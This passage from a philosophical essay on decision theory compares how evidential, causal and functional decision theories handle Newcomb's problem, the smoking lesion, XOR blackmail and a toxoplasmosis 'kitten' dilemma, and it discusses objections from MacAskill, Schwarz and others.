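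The reversed case seems less damaging to CDT than the original is to EDT. In Demski's version, smoking is worth 10 more to a smoke-lover whether or not the robot is on the list, so the information the robot lacks could not change the answer. In the reversed version, the answer depends on that information, and the causal robot errs by ignoring the evidence its own choice provides.

### Blackmail and colored lights

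The robots have to be designed strangely because ordinary self-knowledge would keep them from making the mistake. Self-knowledge doesn't help in XOR blackmail, a problem that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. There is a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest and accurate finds out whether the rumor is true. She writes to you only if either the rumor is false and you will respond by paying her $1,000, or the rumor is true and you will not pay.

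If you pay after receiving the letter, you can be certain that you have no termites, and if you refuse, you can be certain that you do. An EDT agent therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even with perfect knowledge of her own desires, and even if she already knows that she will pay, so neither the tickle defense nor ratification stops her. Her desires can't screen off the termites, because the letter links the termites to the act itself. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

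Paying doesn't affect the termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who would pay lose an average of $10,000 to termites and $990 to the predictor, while people who would refuse lose only the $10,000. Demski notes that an EDT agent who could choose her policy before any letter arrived would choose to refuse. This doesn't help his robots, who have no useful earlier point of view. But XOR blackmail is a problem for the idea he was testing, because EDT and CDT disagree here even when the agent can see all her own motives.

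Isaacs and Levinstein offer what they think is a clearer demonstration, without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light, which is red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

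If he doesn't pay, he should think torture is 90% likely. If he pays, this may be the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself, so a red light is weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein put the chance of torture at 86.7% in that case, using a version in which the two lights differ in brightness to avoid a dispute over how to reason when you don't know which round you are in. An EDT agent pays because torture is then less likely by his estimate. But the captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't. The estimate is lower only because people who pay see more red lights.

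The tickle defense fails in John's case because the relevant fact is his actual choice, and no earlier feeling could replace it. Isaacs and Levinstein allow that ratification would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they are skeptical of ratification because it sometimes rules out every available act. They think EDT's fault is that it recommends paying for better news, and they consider John's case stronger evidence of this fault than XOR blackmail because John tampers directly with a signal.

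John's case also reverses a favorite evidentialist objection to CDT, which is that causal theorists leave Newcomb's problem poorer. Here, the people who follow EDT end up a dollar or two poorer and get nothing in return. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes another case, involving a series of choices, in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. But he doesn't think such comparisons are much evidence for either theory, because for almost any two theories someone can devise a problem in which one of them does better on average.

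## Logical decision theory and the contrast with Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent finds two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

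An EDT agent values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in box B. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance that box B is full, so she takes both.

These calculations closely resemble the ones for the kitten:

| | Newcomb's problem | Kitten dilemma |
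|---|---|---|
| Already settled | Box B is full or empty | You are healthy or infected |
| Sure gain | $1,000 in box A | 1,000 units from petting |
| Act that is good news | Leave box A behind | Go home |
| Act that adds the sure gain | Take both boxes | Pet the kitten |

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with noticing that the same model, relabeled, describes both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke. By the same reasoning, an agent can consistently take one box and go home without petting the kitten, or take both boxes and pet it.

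Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided, but almost everyone thinks the smoker should smoke. Two-boxers use this agreement to argue that if refusing to smoke is irrational, then so is taking one box, and that the predictor simply rewards irrational people.

An LDT agent takes one box and pets the kitten. LDT's supporters therefore have to show that the two problems differ in a way the table leaves out.

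### Why a predictor is different from a parasite

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two problems by the source of the correlation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor works out what the agent's decision procedure will output. If the output were "take one box", he would have predicted that and filled box B. The parasite infected the agent earlier, perhaps through undercooked lamb, in a way unrelated to how she decides about kittens. If her procedure's output were "go home", she would still be infected.

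They call the first relation subjunctive dependence, which holds between two things that compute, or accurately model, the same function. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, you can infer that the other does too, although neither affects the other. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, and buying a green one in Paris would not change the color of the one in Tokyo. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also bases FDT on subjunctive dependence.

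*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the agent's decision function as an input to the predictor's own. This makes the prediction depend on the output of the agent's function, even if the predictor doesn't think the way the agent does.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses causal diagrams in which the agent's decision rule has its own node, separate from her act. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her rule to the way the predictor makes his prediction. In the kitten case, the arrows would run from the parasite through her fondness for cats to her rule. An FDT agent sets the rule from outside, which erases the arrows into it but keeps the arrows out of it, so changing the rule changes the prediction but not the infection.

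In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, the formula is:

FDT: value of a = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | do(my decision procedure outputs a)) × U(o)

This formula differs from the CDT formula only in what the agent sets, which is now the output of her decision procedure instead of her physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares also make the procedure depend on the agent's beliefs, a graph of what depends on what, and her observations. In Newcomb's problem, the formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, the same as EDT. In the kitten problem, it gives the same values as CDT, so petting the kitten is worth 1,000 units more than not petting it, whatever the chance of infection.

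This contrast holds however strong the correlation is. *Counterfactuals*, a post on LessWrong, compares a perfect predictor with a lesion that all smokers and no nonsmokers have. By Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion, the agent should still smoke, because the lesion doesn't model her reasoning even when the correlation is perfect. She does have to imagine a person with the lesion who refrains, which never happens in her world.

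### The calculation with two sets of tastes

The kitten calculation above leaves out the fact that the parasite works by changing people's tastes. An agent's tastes are part of her decision procedure, so an infected agent and a healthy one may be running different procedures.

Yudkowsky and Soares dealt with this for the smoking lesion. They gave their FDT agent, Fiona, one of two utility functions, and she can't tell which is hers. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. With the cancer rates given earlier, her prospect of survival is worth $10,000 if she has the lesion and $990,000 if she doesn't.

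Suppose that Fiona does in fact have the lesion. Let p be the probability she gives to having it, and q the probability she gives to smoking if she had the other tastes. She compares the two possible outputs of the smoke-loving procedure:

Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The difference is p × $1,000, so Fiona smokes. A CDT agent would count the full $1,000 because he imagines changing the act itself, whereas Fiona imagines changing the output of a procedure that controls her body only with probability p.

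The term q × $1,000 is odd, because it uses a smoke-lover's tastes to value smoking in the case where Fiona doesn't have them. A commenter found the same oddity in Demski's robots. The term doesn't affect the comparison here, because it appears in both lines and cancels.

For the kitten, fondness and infection have to be separated, since most people who pet kittens are healthy. Suppose that half of all people value petting at 1,000 units, that the rest mildly dislike it, and that 15% of people are infected. A fond agent who can't tell which group she is in gets:

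Pet: −1,500,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × q × 1,000

Go home: −1,500,000 + 0.5 × q × 1,000

Petting is better by 500 units. The expected loss from infection is 1,500,000 in both lines because neither output would cure anyone.

### Binding yourself in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a test, taken from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, that doesn't assume LDT. A CDT agent is offered two binding contracts. One commits her to taking one box and takes effect before the predictor makes his prediction. The other commits her to not smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She eagerly signs the first because it raises the chance that box B is full from 1% to 99%. She rejects the second because she would give up the pleasure of smoking without improving her health.

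Yudkowsky extended the test to the kitten and to EDT. He argued that, given enough warning, EDT and CDT agents would both commit to taking one box, and to petting the kitten if the average subject prefers petting it. Petting would then no longer be bad news for the EDT agent, who would know she was doing it because of a commitment she made before she saw the kitten.

Signing the contract could also be a symptom of infection. A person who has been fond of cats for years because of the parasite will find a contract to pet one more attractive than a person who dislikes cats will. For an EDT agent who would otherwise go home, signing is worth 1,000 units, but she should refuse if the infection rate is more than 0.01 percentage points higher among people who sign than among people who don't. She faced the same threshold in front of the kitten. If a tenth of the original gap in infection rates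 carries over to the contract, signing is worse for her than refusing by 99,000 units.

Yudkowsky's condition about the average subject may be meant to prevent this. Someone who signs because petting suits most people reveals less about her own tastes than someone who signs because she can't wait. Still, the evidential half of the test works only if her reasons reveal almost nothing, and he doesn't show that they would.

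The causal half doesn't have this problem, since a CDT agent ignores symptoms. It establishes a difference between the two cases that even two-boxers can accept. An agent can change the prediction by changing her disposition early enough, but she can't remove the parasite that way.

Two-boxers deny that this settles what to do once the boxes are in place. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* quotes the philosopher James Joyce on Rachel, who takes both boxes and envies Irene, who is the type to take one. Joyce wrote that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". The Arbital page replies that Rachel's procedure is still computing its answer as she speaks. It could have produced the other answer as much as any of us could do otherwise, so she is choosing her type now. Joyce would presumably say that this choice comes too late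 to fill the box. The test shows that the two problems differ, but not that the difference should matter to someone looking at box B.

### What an LDT agent learns from petting

The 20% figure is a poor guide to the health of an LDT agent who pets the kitten knowing that it is safe. The figure comes from people who had heard about toxoplasmosis before they chose. The warning may have frightened off some cat-lovers and left only the keenest or least cautious, but it doesn't influence her.

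Yudkowsky's solution is to imagine a control group whose members meet the same safe kitten but hear nothing about the parasite. An ideal LDT agent who pets the kitten should consider herself about as likely to be infected as the people in that group who pet it. If she imagines a world in which all LDT agents go home, she should expect the base rate of infection there, for the same reason as Yudkowsky's careful EDT agent.

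Suppose the control group's petters are also infected 20% of the time and the base rate is 15%. Petting is then worse news than leaving by five percentage points, or 500,000 units. The LDT agent can accept this and still pet the kitten, because the same people are infected in both worlds.

This account assumes that petting tells her something about her tastes, which FDT, as Yudkowsky defines it, appears to rule out. The procedure contains a description of itself, including its utility function, so an ideal FDT agent already knows how much she likes kittens, and petting one tells her nothing new about that. She has already raised her estimate of infection, as in the tickle defense. An EDT agent with the same self-knowledge would also pet the kitten, so the dilemma doesn't separate the two theories for the ideal agents that FDT describes.

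Yudkowsky admitted in 2016 that perfect self-knowledge is unrealistic for humans and that nobody had yet formalized uncertain self-knowledge in LDT. He worried that adding something like ratification might lead to endless loops, or to randomized strategies that others could exploit.

The calculation with Fiona's two sets of tastes, published the next year, partly fills this gap. Her procedure uses her real utility function, though she is unsure which function that is. But Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that her tastes are a black box to her, and don't explain how she could calculate with a utility function without noticing which one it was. They also don't say what she should believe afterwards, though their model implies an answer. Someone who values smoking at −$1 won't smoke, so the correct value of q is zero. Once Fiona sees herself smoking, she can therefore be certain that she has the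 lesion.

Arbital's introduction avoids the question of tastes. It imagines a mixture of EDT and LDT agents. Omega, a trustworthy alien, tells them that, by pure chance, 20% of the agents in this sample who are the type to pet the cat are infected, compared with 10% of those who aren't. Say there are 500 of each type, with 100 infected LDT agents and 50 infected EDT agents. If the LDT agents all went home, there would still be 150 infected people in the room. Omega would just have to announce instead that 15% of those who go home are infected.

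This makes LDT's reasoning very clear, but it removes the common cause. The parasite no longer makes anyone fond of cats, and the correlation is instead an accident of sampling.

### Where prediction shades into correlation

FDT's answers depend on a graph of what depends on what, which its formula takes as given. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out this graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Arbital likewise says that there is no general method for building causal models that include logical facts.

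In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which draws on his referee's report on the 2017 paper, Schwarz objects that the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Her procedure is a fixed mathematical function, so it could not have had a different output. Anything follows from supposing that it did, including that box B contains a round square. He asks why she doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which could at least be true. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general worry by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims, some of which must be false.

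Explaining the contrast between Newcomb's problem and the toxoplasmosis dilemma may not require impossible suppositions. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish physical from logical causation and find that both give the same graph for Newcomb's problem. A version of CDT that chose a decision rule in advance, rather than an act, would also take one box. The logical notion matters in other cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself.

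William MacAskill raises a more practical difficulty in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He points out that most ways of predicting a person's choice don't involve modeling her decision procedure. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might know only where you come from. With these prizes, an EDT agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. An FDT agent would treat the link with nationality as mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made his predictions.

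Demski suggested accepting this result, and MacAskill replied that FDT would then lose much of its motivation. But anyone who would pet the kitten should find the result natural, because being Scottish influences both your choice and the contents of the box, just as the parasite influences both petting and health. The objection seems stronger against people who want to take one box in every version of Newcomb's problem than against LDT's treatment of the kitten.

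A predictor who knows only how you have acted in the past is harder to classify. MacAskill counts him among those who aren't modeling you, but *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* regards modeling someone's decision function as very similar to judging them by their reputation. If your past choices came from the procedure you are using now, the predictor has seen samples of its output, but it is unclear whether that means he has a model of it.

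MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between a common cause and a prediction, although FDT needs one. His example begins with a lesion that influences both your choice and the contents of the box. He then adds a person who inspects the lesion and fills the box according to what it will make you do, and he gradually varies how sophisticated that person is. At some point FDT's advice must switch, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make the difference.

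CDT agents also switch suddenly between acts. One will pet a kitten that has a 1 in 11,000 chance of infecting her but refuse one that has a 1 in 9,000 chance. Near her threshold, though, the two acts are almost equally good. Under FDT, taking one box goes from being worth $1,000 less than taking both to being worth $979,000 more as soon as an arrow is added to the graph.

An agent could smooth out this jump by being unsure which graph is right and averaging over them. She would then take one box once she thought there was about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the prediction depended on her procedure. The same averaging creates a risk in the kitten case. If going home lowered her chance of infection from 20% to 10%, it would be better than petting the kitten by 999,000 units. She should therefore pet the kitten only if she is more than 99.9% sure that her infection doesn't depend on her procedure.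 That much confidence seems reasonable for a parasite she swallowed years ago.

MacAskill's last objection is that there is no deeper fact about which algorithm a physical process is running, and that on most accounts a great many processes run a great many algorithms at once. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. Depending on how we read the display, it is computing either something different from ours or the same thing in another notation. If he is right, even *Toxoplasma* might count as a copy of your decision procedure on some reading, and a proponent of LDT would need a reason to reject that reading before concluding that you should pet the kitten. Demski replied in a comment that such problems affect other decision theories as well, and that FDT's vagueness was partly deliberate because the name was meant to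 cover a family of theories, but neither point provides a criterion for rejecting such a reading.

### The advice to abandon the smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares advised philosophers to abandon the smoking lesion partly because it gives the EDT agent false beliefs. They also agreed with Eells that an agent who doesn't know her own desires is contrived. They included the problem only for its historical importance and preferred cases such as XOR blackmail.

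The kitten version doesn't require readers to forget that cigarettes cause cancer. It also partly answers the complaint about false beliefs, since you can know that the infection rates describe other people and still wonder whether they apply to you.

The toxoplasmosis version doesn't solve the problem of self-knowledge, and arguably makes it worse. A lesion in an artery is hidden, so a reader can suppose that the smoker doesn't know how it has affected her. But the kitten is in front of you, and you can hardly look at it without noticing whether you want to pet it.
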